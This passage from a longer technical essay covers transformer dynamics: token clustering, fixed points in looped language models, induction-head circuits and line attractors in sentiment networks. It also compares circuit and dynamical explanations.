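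With weights that average to zero, there is no attraction on average, yet the tokens can still cluster. Let $m$ be the average inner product over all pairs of tokens, counting each token's product with itself. For small $\beta$, many dimensions and tokens that start at acute angles to each other, Koubbi and colleagues proved that $m$ closely follows

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = m(1-m),$$

so it rises towards 1. The reason is simple when $\beta = 0$. Every token attends equally to all the others, so attention adds the same vector to each of them. This aligns their directions, and here, unlike in a pre-norm transformer, rescaling to length 1 also brings their positions closer.

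When $\beta$ is large, different tokens attend to different sources and receive different additions. Koubbi and colleagues proved that, in this case, the inner products between tokens that are spread fairly evenly over the sphere hardly change until a time comparable to the number of dimensions.

Random layers can align tokens even without attention. *Random Quadratic Form on a Sphere* (2026) models only the linear part of the MLPs, with new random weights at each layer. A long product of random matrices typically stretches one direction far more than the rest, so different vectors end up nearly parallel or nearly opposite. Clustering in an untrained network therefore does not necessarily show that tokens attract each other.

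Koubbi and colleagues suggest that their results justify approximating trained deep transformers with models that have tied weights. But their theorems require independent layers, and they note that training makes the layers dependent on each other.

### Token alignment in GPT-2

Farid measured how closely the tokens' directions agree in GPT-2, which has 12 layers. The measure is the length of the average direction,

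$$\rho_l = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i}{|x_i|}\right|,$$

where $x_i$ is token $i$'s vector as it enters layer $l$. It equals 1 when all the vectors point the same way and $1/\sqrt{n}$ when they are all perpendicular. Averaged over 20 prompts, it rose from 0.19 to 0.80 when the model had random weights. In the trained model it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

The result for random weights agrees with the theory in direction. The quantity $m$ in Koubbi and colleagues' equation equals $\rho^2$, so it rose from about 0.04 to 0.64, a rise their equation produces in 3.9 units of time. One can choose the time scale to match both endpoints, so a closer test would check whether the layers in between follow the predicted S-shaped curve. Failing that test would not contradict the theorem, because GPT-2, unlike the theorem's model, has MLPs and does not rescale its residual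 stream.

In the trained model, the tokens are already well aligned before the first layer acts, so their alignment comes from the embeddings. The layers neither increase it steadily nor remove it. Farid suggests that the learned matrices and MLPs may keep tokens from clustering, much as differences in natural frequency keep coupled oscillators from synchronizing, but has not tested this. A simpler possibility is that the embeddings share a large common component that persists through the stack. Subtracting the average state over many other prompts before computing $\rho$ would show how much of the alignment remains.

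A steady $\rho$ does not rule out clusters either. It is 0.81 when every pair of tokens is about 49 degrees apart, and also when the tokens form two tight clusters of equal size 72 degrees apart. A histogram of pairwise angles, like the one for ALBERT, would distinguish these cases.

Training can concentrate the effects of perturbations into fewer directions without making the tokens of a prompt more alike, so the measurement does not show that training reduces every kind of convergence. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* found that small changes to the input of OLMo 3 7B spread over an effective 326 directions by the last layer in the untrained model, but only about 42 in the trained one.

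### Long-lived transients and finite depth

Farid argues that the layers of a finite-depth stack fall within a long-lived transient like the one in the metastability theorem. A long-lived transient suits a transformer better than a limit at infinite depth because it involves two finite times. Clusters have to form before the last layer, and they would have to last well beyond it.

However, an arrangement can look stable because the tokens have had too little time to move noticeably. At $\beta = 10$, two perpendicular tokens approach each other by only an eighth of a degree in 24 units of time. Evidence for metastability must therefore include the fast early phase as well as the slow one. The $\rho$ of trained GPT-2 shows no clear sign of a fast phase.

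Liu and colleagues found that each middle layer of Pythia-410M turns a typical token's vector by about 26 degrees, whereas every token is nearly at rest in a metastable state of the particle model. The arrangement of the tokens relative to each other could still change slowly if they turn together. But the theorem does not establish this for unshared weights, since each new layer can pull the tokens into a different arrangement.

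Finite-time growth rates are therefore a better starting point for a trained transformer. They require no assumption about the weights, while describing the behavior as a long-lived transient makes a further claim about how the rates differ between layers and directions. That claim would be justified if the tokens within each group quickly moved closer together in the early layers and the groups then stayed the same distance apart until the last layer.

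## Models that reuse the same layers

Looped models apply one block of layers several times in each forward pass. Because the same map repeats, the classical definitions of fixed point and attractor apply unchanged. Researchers can also test a claim of convergence directly by running the block hundreds of times.

### Loops and input injection

Most looped language models have three parts. A few ordinary layers, the prelude, turn the prompt into vectors $e$. A block of shared layers then updates a state $x$ again and again, and a few more ordinary layers, the coda, turn the last state into next-token probabilities. Each pass through the block computes

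$$x_{r+1} = g(x_r, e).$$

Supplying $e$ on every pass is called input injection. Since $e$ is constant for a given prompt, the block applies the same map on every pass, much like Sussillo and Barak's recurrent networks with their input held constant.

When the prompt is injected at every step, each prompt can have its own fixed point. For example, under the rule $x_{r+1} = 0.5x_r + e$, where $e$ represents the injected prompt, every starting state approaches $2e$. Without injection, the prompt only sets the starting state, so after full convergence the final state would no longer depend on it. Under $x_{r+1} = 0.5x_r$, every starting state approaches zero.

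The relabelling argument is also much weaker here. The block's output is its own next input, so both must use the same coordinates for the model to remain one repeated map. Changing those coordinates then leaves the eigenvalues of the block's Jacobian at a fixed point unchanged.

A single token in a looped model still follows a changing rule, because the earlier tokens it attends to change from pass to pass. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, prove a condition under which it converges anyway. Suppose that a token's update multiplies the distance between any two of its own states by at most $\kappa < 1$, and that a change in the earlier tokens alters the result by at most $\beta$ times the size of the change. If $\delta_r$ is the token's distance from its limit and $\eta_r$ is the earlier tokens' distance from theirs, then

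$$\delta_{r+1} \le \kappa\,\delta_r + \beta\,\eta_r,$$

so $\delta_r$ shrinks to zero whenever $\eta_r$ does. The first token has no earlier tokens to wait for, so it converges, then the second does, and so on. Each token's rule changes, but it changes less and less. The weights of an ordinary transformer have no such tendency to settle from layer to layer.

### Four models run for 128 passes

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney and colleagues ran four looped models for 128 passes on 256 GSM8K problems with their solutions. In three of the models, the hidden states eventually stopped changing from one pass to the next.

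| Model | Layers in prelude, block and coda | Passes in training | Input injection | Reaches a fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No | No |

(Retrofitted Llama is an ordinary Llama model that its developers converted into a looped one and trained further.)

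Blayney and colleagues measured how far each layer's state on each pass was from its state on the 128th pass. This distance must be zero at the 128th pass in any model, and it would shrink gradually if the state moved at a steady speed. In three of the models, it was already close to zero after a few passes. Ouro's state kept drifting, even though its steps from one pass to the next became small. Small steps do not guarantee convergence. If the step on pass $r$ has length $1/r$, the 128th step is less than 1% of the first, yet the total distance grows without limit.

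The states of a few tokens in Huginn orbited or drifted steadily instead of settling. These made up 0.02% of tokens normally, and 0.14% when a long description of the assistant's character preceded the problem. Both figures may be too low because the test could miss small orbits. It counted a token as settled if its state stayed within about 18 degrees of its final direction on at least 90% of the passes.

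A state can stop changing without attracting nearby states. Huang and colleagues provide better evidence for attraction. They trained small looped models and ran them for up to 1,024 passes on 304 texts. They computed the last token's final state in two ways, first by running all tokens together, and then by running the last token alone after the earlier tokens had converged. Wherever all the runs converged, the two final states differed by less than two millionths of their size. The same checks succeeded when the last token started from zero instead of random noise. Different starting points and paths therefore led to the same state, which no experiment described above has shown for an ordinary transformer. However, about a third of the texts failed the strict convergence checks.

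### One fixed point for the block, a cycle for its layers

Let the block consist of layers $F_1, \dots, F_k$, leaving out the injection, which doesn't affect the argument. A fixed point $x^*$ of the block satisfies

$$F_k \circ \dots \circ F_2 \circ F_1(x^*) = x^*.$$

Applying $F_1$ to both sides and writing $y = F_1(x^*)$ gives

$$F_1 \circ F_k \circ \dots \circ F_2(y) = y,$$

so $y$ is a fixed point of the same loop when one starts counting at the second layer. Repeating this step gives one recurring state for each layer.

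Blayney and colleagues describe this as each layer reaching its own fixed point. The layer may still change that state, mapping it to the next layer's recurring state, and the model repeats a closed cycle, like the alternation between $-2/3$ and $+2/3$ in the earlier example of two maps.

Blayney and colleagues prove that a head's attention weights change between passes by at most a constant times the change in the state, so attention settles as the state does. In their measurements over eight passes, a layer's attention pattern was most similar to the same layer's pattern on other passes. This was true even of Ouro, though its patterns drifted later.

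Once a loop has converged, further passes leave the output unchanged, so any benefit from looping must come from earlier passes. In Huginn, a simple classifier trained on the internal states got much better at answering science questions over roughly the first ten passes, then levelled off.

### The stability condition

To explain why injection helps, Blayney and colleagues follow the developers of Parcae and split the update into a linear part and a remainder:

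$$x_{r+1} = A x_r + B e + R(x_r, e).$$

The matrix $A$ determines how much of the old state carries over, and $R$ contains the nonlinear effects of attention and the MLPs. Without $R$, each pass would multiply the gap between two trajectories by $A$. The gap would shrink to zero over repeated passes exactly when the spectral radius of $A$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. Eigenvalues are informative here because every pass applies the same matrix.

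In a model without injection, the skip connections carry the state over in full, so $A$ is the identity and its spectral radius is 1. The retrofitted models combine the old state and the input with a learned matrix, and $A$ is the part of this matrix that acts on the state. When its entries are random with standard deviation $\sigma$, the spectral radius is close to $\sigma\sqrt{D}$ for vectors of $D$ numbers. A common initialization sets $\sigma = \sqrt{2/(3D)}$, which gives about 0.82. After training, Blayney and colleagues measured the following values:

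| Model | Spectral radius of $A$ |
|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 0.24 |
| Retrofitted TinyLlama | 0.45 |
| Retrofitted Llama | 0.48 |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | 0.52 |

The analysis does not strictly apply to Huginn, because that model normalizes the state itself. For the other three, the values describe only the linear part. Behavior near a fixed point depends on the Jacobian of the whole update, which is $A$ plus the derivative of $R$. In one dimension, if $A = 0.5$ and $R$ has slope 0.8, the total is 1.3 and small differences grow. If $A = 1$ and $R$ has slope $-0.5$, the total is 0.5 and they shrink. A spectral radius below 1 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the full model to converge. The runs of 128 passes are stronger evidence than the radii.

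An experiment with $A$ shows that the linear part matters in practice. Blayney and colleagues replaced the matrix with a single number $\rho$ in versions of the 140-million-parameter Parcae, which they trained with an average of 8 passes and a maximum of 16. With $\rho = 0.25$, perplexity and attention patterns stayed steady up to 128 passes. With $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing, and perplexity rose once the model ran for more passes than it had in training.

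Blayney and colleagues also compared untrained 12-layer models with different kinds of normalization. Without injection, none was stable, but the pre-norm version looked stable by cosine similarity. Its state kept growing, so each pass changed it less relative to its length, as in the earlier example of vectors that lengthen with depth. With injection, most versions reached a fixed point, but the version with Ouro's normalization remained unstable, and some 16-layer pre-norm models oscillated.

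### Whether to train for fixed points

Developers disagree about whether looped models should have fixed points. Huang and colleagues describe two camps. The first, which they say includes Ouro's developers, uses a small, fixed number of passes and does not aim for convergence. The second trains models to approach fixed points and runs more passes. Huang and colleagues belong to the second camp, and their main argument concerns computing resources.

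When a model generates text, it stores keys and values, the vectors through which later tokens attend to earlier ones. A looped model normally stores a separate set for every pass through every layer. If the states have settled by the last pass, each shared layer can use its last set in place of its earlier ones. The models in this study have one prelude layer, two shared layers and one coda layer, so with five passes this reduces the sets from 12 to 4. The table gives the results for the largest models, which have about 1.6 billion parameters excluding embeddings.

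| Passes in training | GSM8K, 12 sets | GSM8K, 4 sets | Average of seven tasks, 12 sets | Average of seven tasks, 4 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 50.64% | 21.23% | 59.90% | 56.90% |
| Random, as in Huginn | 44.12% | 47.61% | 58.95% | 59.30% |
| Random, with learned probabilities | 50.27% | 47.92% | 60.15% | 60.00% |

Both random schemes average about five passes. The third scheme adjusts the probability of each number of passes during training, favouring those that give good predictions while keeping some variety.

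The model that always used five passes lost more than half its arithmetic score when it shared keys and values. But with all 12 sets it did as well as any of the others, so a model doesn't need to be near a fixed point to predict well at the depth it was trained for. Huginn's scheme lowered the GSM8K score by 6.5 points at that depth, and the learned probabilities recovered nearly all of those points. Huang and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

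The small version of the always-five model has fixed points too. In the long runs, it passed the strict convergence checks on 206 of the 304 texts, compared with 191 for the model trained with Huginn's scheme. After five passes, however, it is further from its fixed points than the other model. When Huang and colleagues froze the earlier tokens at that depth, the last token's final state was typically off by 27% in the always-five model and by 3.3% in the other. The earlier tokens took a median of 152.5 passes to converge strictly in the always-five model and 114 in the other.

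The always-five model's predictions also get worse as it moves towards its fixed point. Its perplexity on WikiText-103 was 20.62 after 5 passes and 26.09 after 64. The model has an attracting state, but that state plays no part in its normal operation. So even where the classical definitions apply, finding an attractor does not explain how a model produces its answers.

Training can bring the fixed point closer. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the number of passes at five but computed the training signal through only the last two. Those two passes had to turn whatever state they received into a good prediction, which favours states that further passes do not change. Perplexity rose only from 22.29 after 5 passes to 22.71 after 64, although the result after 5 passes was worse than before. Without injection, the method failed, with a perplexity of 1,046, because the prompt was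 then held only in the state and training tended to erase it.

Additional passes can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model first predicts the correct token, then predicts a wrong one with more passes.

### Models that solve for their equilibrium

Bai, Kolter and Koltun took the idea of a fixed point further in 2019 with deep equilibrium models. These define the model's internal state as the solution of $z = f(z, e)$ and find it with a numerical solver, so nobody has to choose a number of passes. Differentiating both sides of the equation with respect to the weights $\theta$ gives

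$$\frac{dz^*}{d\theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta},$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of $f$ with respect to $z$ at the solution $z^*$. The path to the solution does not appear in this formula. Training therefore needs no record of the path, and its memory use does not grow with the number of solver steps.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, apply this approach to larger language models, which they call Attractor Models. An ordinary stack of layers, the backbone, proposes an output vector $y_0$ for each token. A small shared module $T$ then refines it,

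$$y_{r+1} = T(y_r + y_0),$$

until the relative change falls below a tolerance. Adding $y_0$ on every step is again input injection. In a 60-million-parameter version, 99.7% of tokens converged with it and only 12.4% without it, and perplexity was 34.05 compared with 51.92.

At 770 million parameters, the Attractor Model reached a validation perplexity of 12.09, compared with 12.49 for Parcae and 13.08 for an ordinary transformer. Across model sizes, it used 25% to 31% less training computation than Parcae. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad matched the models by parameter count, but their settings list 37 layers for the largest Attractor Model and 18 layers of the same width for the other two. Some of the improvement may come from the extra layers.

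After training, the shared module was almost unnecessary. Decoding the backbone's proposal directly gave nearly the same quality as refining it, and for the smallest model it matched or beat Parcae with eight passes. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad conclude that the backbone learns to start near the equilibrium. In the largest model, the backbone makes up 35 of the 37 layers, and each of these has its own weights. An ordinary stack can therefore learn to produce a state close to a fixed point of the module that follows it, though the stack's own layers need not converge to anything.

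Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also argue that solving for an equilibrium keeps a model stable. For $x = ax + e$, the solution is $e/(1-a)$, so its sensitivity to $e$ is 10 when $a = 0.9$ and 100 when $a = 0.99$. Training signals grow in the same way as an eigenvalue of $J$ approaches 1, which should stop training from crossing into instability. Training with a set number of passes has no such barrier, since an update that reaches the right answer on the last pass can still solve the training task even if another pass would move away from that answer. The results of the always-five model fit this second point. The barrier is less certain, because a very large training signal could also push the weights across it in one step, and the two smaller language models used an approximation that leaves out the inverse $(I-J)^{-1}$.

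Results on puzzles are mixed. With 27 million parameters, an Attractor Model solved 91.4% of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, while the Tiny Recursive Model, which uses a fixed number of passes, solved none. With 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model solved 74.7% and the Attractor Model solved 54.3%.

Fixed points seem to let looped models take fewer resources to run and make them safer to extend beyond their training depth, but it is much less clear that they improve the models' predictions. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether a stable limit helps or restricts a model's reasoning.

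### The stages within one pass

Ordinary transformers tend to go through stages. Attention mixes information between tokens most strongly in some layers, the middle layers hold the representations most useful for other tasks, and the last layers refine the next-token prediction. Blayney and colleagues looked for the same stages in looped models. They measured mixing by the entropy of each head's attention weights, scaled so that 0 means attending to a single token and 1 means attending equally to all available tokens. They correlated the entropy profile over one pass with that of a comparable ordinary model.

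| Model | Correlation with ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0.47 |
| Huginn-0125 | −0.24 |

The two highest correlations are less impressive than they look because Retrofitted Llama inherited its weights from the kind of model it resembles, and both models' profiles include the prelude and coda. Only 6 of 14 layers in one profile and 6 of 18 in the other belong to the loop. Ouro is a better test because it repeats all its layers and its developers trained it from scratch. Its correlation is moderate. Further support comes from small models that Blayney and colleagues trained with exactly four passes and a loss only at the end, which also developed stages that repeated on every pass.

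The stages are also visible in the predictions. In Ouro, the accuracy of the logit lens rises towards the end of a pass, falls in the early layers of the next, and then rises again. With each new pass, the model seems to convert its state out of the form suited to output and then back into it.

### What carries over to separate weights

Stages and fixed points occur independently. Ouro has the stages but keeps drifting, while Huginn settles without the usual stages. The stages that ordinary transformers share with models that reuse layers therefore suggest that layers divide up the work similarly in both, but they aren't evidence that ordinary transformers also approach fixed points.

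Convergence in a looped model means that a layer receives the same state on successive passes. An ordinary transformer makes only one pass, so it has no second state to compare with the first. Comparing neighbouring layers would miss convergence even in a loop that has fully converged, because the state still changes from one layer to the next within each pass.

Standard transformers also lack the conditions that helped looped models converge. They do not add the prompt back in at each layer, their skip connections carry the state over in full, and they are trained at a single depth. In these respects they resemble Ouro and the always-five model more than Parcae. Their layers could still bring states together in some other way, but results from looped models give no reason to expect it.

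Looped models are useful for checking the evidence for convergence in ordinary transformers. In the untrained pre-norm loops without injection, cosine similarity was high and relative steps were shrinking. Only longer runs and the growing length of the state showed that the state had not converged. Researchers cannot run an ordinary transformer past its last layer, so high similarity and shrinking steps are weaker evidence of convergence there.

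Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers for comparison. One with 12 separate layers averaged 61.47% on the seven tasks, and one with 4 averaged 51.08%. The best looped model averaged 60.00%, applying layers 12 times with a third of the 12-layer model's layer parameters. A repeated block can therefore nearly match separate layers on these tasks, but separately trained layers don't necessarily compute something close to a repeated map. When researchers loop part of an ordinary model without retraining it, several extra passes usually make it worse. The Llama layers in the retrofitted model had input injection and further training before they formed a loop that settles.

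## What a circuit description and a dynamical description each explain

The looped models show that what a model's parts do and how its states change are separate questions. Researchers answer the first with a circuit explanation, which names the parts that produce a behaviour, and the second with a dynamical explanation, which describes how the possible states are arranged and whether differences between them grow or shrink.

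### Circuits and the induction head

A circuit claim specifies what particular components, such as attention heads, each read from the residual stream and write back to it. Researchers can test the claim by removing or altering a component and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

Elhage and colleagues give the example of induction heads, which they found in small models that have attention layers but no MLPs. An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. After "Ada Quill met Tom. Later, Ada", it makes "Quill" more likely, even if the two names never appeared together in training. (Assume that each name is one token.)

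We can separate which tokens a head attends to from what it copies from them. Token $i$ attends to token $j$ according to the score $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$, and the head adds $W_{OV}\,x_j$, multiplied by the attention weight, to token $i$'s vector. Both matrices come from the head's learned weights.

The behaviour needs two heads in different layers. The earlier one attends from each token to the token just before it and copies what it finds there. The vector for "Quill" then contains roughly

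$$e_{\text{Quill}} + P\,e_{\text{Ada}},$$

where $e$ is a token's initial vector and $P$ is the earlier head's $W_{OV}$. When the later head processes the second "Ada", its score for "Quill" includes the term

$$e_{\text{Ada}}^\top\, W_{QK}\, P\; e_{\text{Ada}}.$$

If the matrix $W_{QK}P$ gives a high value when the tokens on both sides match and a low value otherwise, the head attends to the token that followed "Ada" last time. Its own $W_{OV}$ then copies "Quill" in a form that raises its score as the next token.

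With only one attention layer, the vector for "Quill" would contain no information about "Ada" when the head reads it. This is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. A one-layer model can learn only fixed associations, in which a particular earlier token and the current token together make a particular next token more likely.

The account predicts the results of specific interventions. Deleting the earlier head's output from the vector for "Quill" should stop the later head from attending to "Quill". Replacing that output with the one the head would have produced after "Tom" should make the model predict "Quill" after "Tom" and no longer after "Ada". Replacement is the stricter test, because general damage to the model could also stop it from predicting "Quill" but is unlikely to make it predict "Quill" after "Tom".

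### The line attractor in sentiment classifiers

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, give a dynamical explanation of networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on reviews from Yelp and IMDB and on sentences from film reviews. Each network reads one word at a time and updates its state by

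$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for the current word.

The researchers used Sussillo and Barak's method to search each network for states that hardly change when there is no input, and found about 500. These approximate fixed points lay along a curve. When the researchers started a network from a randomly chosen state and gave it no input, the state almost stopped moving within a few steps. A curve that states move towards but hardly move along is called a line attractor, and a position on it can store a running total. Words such as "amazing" move the state one way along the curve, words such as "horrible" move it the other way, and neutral words barely move it. The state's position at the end of the review determines whether the network classifies the review as positive or negative.

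To measure how long a word's influence lasts, Maheswaranathan and colleagues approximated $F$ near each fixed point by a linear map. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of $F$ with respect to the state and $B$ the Jacobian with respect to the input. A word $x$ with $k$ words after it changes the final state by about

$$J^k B x = \sum_a \lambda_a^k\; r_a\,(\ell_a^\top B x).$$

The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how much of the word's effect the network stores in mode $a$, the right eigenvector $r_a$ is the direction in which the effect is stored, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_a$ determines how fast it fades. The time constant $1/|\ln|\lambda_a||$ is the number of words after which about 37% of the stored effect remains. In an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps) trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100,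 while the average review had about 175 words. The third row of the table is a hypothetical faster mode for comparison.

| Time constant in words | Eigenvalue | Share left after 175 words |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.905 | less than 0.00001% |

The slowest mode's right eigenvector pointed along the curve, and the curve was aligned with the direction the output step reads. The network therefore mostly counts positive and negative words.

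This explanation depends on shared weights. The power $J^k$ appears because the same map acts at every word. In a transformer, a difference passes through $k$ different Jacobians, and one layer may erase a direction that the previous layer preserved. The recurrent network's map does change with the input, but neutral words have so little effect that the map without input approximates much of the network's behavior well.

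The linear approximation was off by about 10% after one step, and the errors accumulated. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues used it to classify whole reviews, it did much worse than the LSTM. The eigenvectors explain how the network keeps a total, but the approximation cannot replace the network. (A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the task itself requires little more than adding up evidence.)

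A simple count also can't explain how a network might process "not bad". Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected an additional mechanism because the networks with gates did better than a classifier that ignores word order. This advantage was clear only on Yelp, where the LSTM reached 95.05% and the classifier 93.37%. On IMDB, the classifier beat all four networks. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) then examined an artificial task in which "not" affected the next four words and "extremely" only the next one. The trained network again had a line attractor, and also had modes that faded quickly after either word.

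The line attractor appeared in nearly all combinations of network and dataset, although a list of gates and units would have to be different for each of the four kinds of network. More generally, according to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), a recurrent network that sorts text into $N$ categories typically has attractors that form an $(N-1)$-dimensional simplex, which is a line for two categories and a triangle for three.

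### The dispute in neuroscience and philosophy

Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement about the brain. *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, a 2023 CCN conference session whose speakers included David Barack and John Krakauer, contrasted the two views. The Sherringtonian view, named after a physiologist who studied reflexes, explains behaviour by what single neurons do and how they connect. The Hopfieldian view, named after a physicist who modelled memories as attractors, explains behaviour by movement through a space in which each point is a pattern of activity across many neurons.

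Sherringtonians and Hopfieldians agree that populations consist of neurons, but they disagree about which matters more for explanation. Hopfieldians point out that different samples of neurons from one population can reveal the same trajectories, so the exact connections seem secondary. A Sherringtonian can answer that the connections produce the trajectories.

Fernando and Guitchounts extend this dispute to transformers. They compare research on circuits to the idea of "grandmother cells", neurons that each respond to one concept. The comparison does not fit the induction head well, because the head's two matrices act on directions in the residual stream, and the circuit description does not need a neuron for "Ada".

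The philosophers Chemero and Silberstein (2008) argue in *After the Philosophy of Mind* that a dynamical model is a sufficient explanation if it accurately describes what happens and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. In one experiment they discuss, two people sat facing each other and moved their fingers up and down. Their movements synchronized when their eyes were open and drifted out of sync when their eyes were closed. A model can capture this with a single parameter, whether the eyes are open or closed, and leave out the retinas, nerves and muscles.

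Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, reply that such a model only redescribes the behaviour unless its variables match the components, activities, properties or organization of a mechanism, and the dependencies between those variables match causal relations in the mechanism. Accurate prediction is not enough for them. A falling barometer reading, for example, predicts a storm but does not cause it.

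The induction head easily meets this requirement. The line attractor may also meet it, depending on how strictly one interprets the requirement. A position on the curve is not a component of the network, but it is a property of the network's state, the output step uses it, and an experimenter could change it. Ross (2015) reports in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* that Kaplan elsewhere requires only that at least some variables and dependencies match, and the line attractor should meet that weaker requirement.

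Ross argues that the requirement excludes some good explanations. The main example is a group of neurons called class I, whose firing rate rises smoothly from zero as the current into them increases. These neurons differ greatly in their molecular parts. There are more than 100 kinds of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen kinds of ion channel. In 1986 Ermentrout and Kopell proved that a whole family of models of such neurons can be transformed into one equation,

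$$\theta' = (1-\cos\theta) + (1+\cos\theta)\,r,$$

where $r$ represents the input and $\theta$ is a position on a circle. One trip around the circle is one firing. Substituting $v = \tan(\theta/2)$ turns the equation into $v' = v^2 + r$. For negative $r$ this has a stable resting point. For positive $r$ the state keeps going around, and each trip takes a time of $\pi/\sqrt{r}$. The firing rate is then $\sqrt{r}/\pi$, which rises smoothly from zero, as in class I neurons.

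The variable $\theta$ does not correspond to any part of a neuron, so Ross concludes that the model fails Kaplan and Craver's requirement. The model still explains why neurons with such different parts behave alike. Ross adds that the equation alone might only describe the behaviour, and that the explanation also requires the mathematical steps that derive the equation from the detailed models. Chytas and Singh provide no such steps for their concept attractors, since they fitted a contracting map to a transformer's states instead of deriving it from the layers.

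### The case for each kind of explanation

A transformer suits circuit research better than a brain does. Researchers can read every weight and alter any head exactly. Each layer also acts only once per forward pass, so a description of which head writes a signal and which later head reads it can cover the signal's whole history. When the rule changes at every layer, researchers have no general reason to expect that a few dynamical variables will summarize what happens.

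Circuit descriptions are hard to scale to large models. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and had much less success with MLPs than with attention. If one holds the attention weights fixed and ignores normalization, a model without MLPs is a sum over paths, and at each layer a path either skips the layer or goes through one head. Two layers with 12 heads each give $13^2 = 169$ paths, but 32 layers with 32 heads each give $33^{32}$, or about $4 \times 10^{48}$. Researchers can examine only a tiny fraction of these, so they may miss an effect that is spread over very many paths.

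Dynamical research works best on questions about the combined effect of all the paths, such as whether a small error early in the model will still matter at the end. It may also be more useful when the parts do not have distinct jobs. Chemero and Silberstein cite the philosopher William Bechtel's view that mechanistic explanation is difficult for such systems and for those whose behaviour comes mainly from nonlinear interactions. If most of a transformer's layers make rough estimates of the same change, as Liu and colleagues propose, naming each layer's job would explain little.

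For small differences, both approaches study the same mathematical object. Let $D_l$ be the derivative of what layer $l$ adds. With two layers, a small difference between inputs gets multiplied by

$$(I + D_1)(I + D_0) = I + D_0 + D_1 + D_1 D_0.$$

Each term on the right is a route to the output, either along the skip connections alone, through one layer, or through both layers. Circuit researchers study the terms separately, and dividing them further by head gives the paths counted above. Dynamical researchers measure how much the whole product stretches a difference.

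Each approach can leave out what the other shows. Suppose one layer triples a difference and the next divides it by three, so that $D_0 = 2$ and $D_1 = -2/3$. The four terms are $1$, $2$, $-2/3$ and $-4/3$, which sum to 1. The overall growth rate is zero, so it doesn't show that two strong effects cancelled. Someone who studied only the largest term, 2, would see a strong effect but might not realise that the two layers together leave the difference unchanged.

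Chemero and Silberstein conclude that the two kinds of explanation describe a system at different levels of abstraction and answer different questions, and that neither is more fundamental. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, challenges the view that dynamical explanations are a separate, non-mechanistic kind. Ross and Woodward, in *Brains, Networks and Dynamics*, argue that explanations based on brain networks often depend on assumptions about how signals travel through the networks, not on the wiring alone.

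The same applies to the induction head. In a deep model, many layers may lie between the head that writes "the previous token was Ada" and the head that reads it. The circuit works only if those layers leave the message intact. Elhage and colleagues assume that information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some heads and neurons delete information. The circuit explanation therefore depends on a dynamical question, whether the message persists.

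This is the most convincing argument that each approach is incomplete without the other. The two can still predict different results for the same experiment.

### Tests for a dynamical claim about a transformer

A dynamical claim should still hold after a reasonable change of coordinates. Ermentrout and Kopell's result shows that changing coordinates can be legitimate and useful, but they apply one change to a neuron's whole motion. The relabelling argument uses a different change at every layer, which can make the state appear constant across the layers of any invertible stack. For a transformer, a reasonable change is therefore the same at every depth and does not stretch some directions enormously more than others. The line attractor claim still holds after any such change because the fixed points remain fixed and the eigenvalues of $J$ stay the same.

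Fernando and Guitchounts's count of rotations is less secure, because it follows single coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Repeating the count in randomly rotated coordinates would show how much the result depends on the original ones. If it depends on them heavily, Fernando and Guitchounts would need to justify using those coordinates.

A claim should also predict the result of an intervention nobody has tried yet. Kaplan and Craver's objection to mere prediction is weaker here, because the experimenter changes the state directly instead of only observing it. Fernando and Guitchounts set a similar standard when they define understanding, roughly, as the ability to predict how changing the input or the model would affect the output.

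For example, a researcher could use one set of prompts to find a direction in which differences shrink between layers 10 and 20 and another in which they grow, then predict how far equal pushes in the two directions will move the state at layer 20 on new prompts. Tiny pushes on the original prompts would be too easy a test, because they would only measure the same derivatives again. Another researcher could predict the same results from the heads and neurons that read each direction, so that the two approaches could be compared directly.

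Finally, attraction has to mean more than later layers writing the same thing whatever happened earlier. The replay control tests for this after an experiment, but researchers can also predict beforehand how the layers' additions will change in response to a displacement, and so how much of the displacement will remain at a given layer.

The description of an induction head is also a claim about how a later component responds to an earlier one. If the later head attended to "Quill" regardless of the message in its vector, removing the message would change nothing and the proposed circuit would be wrong.

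## Phenomena on which the two kinds of description can be compared

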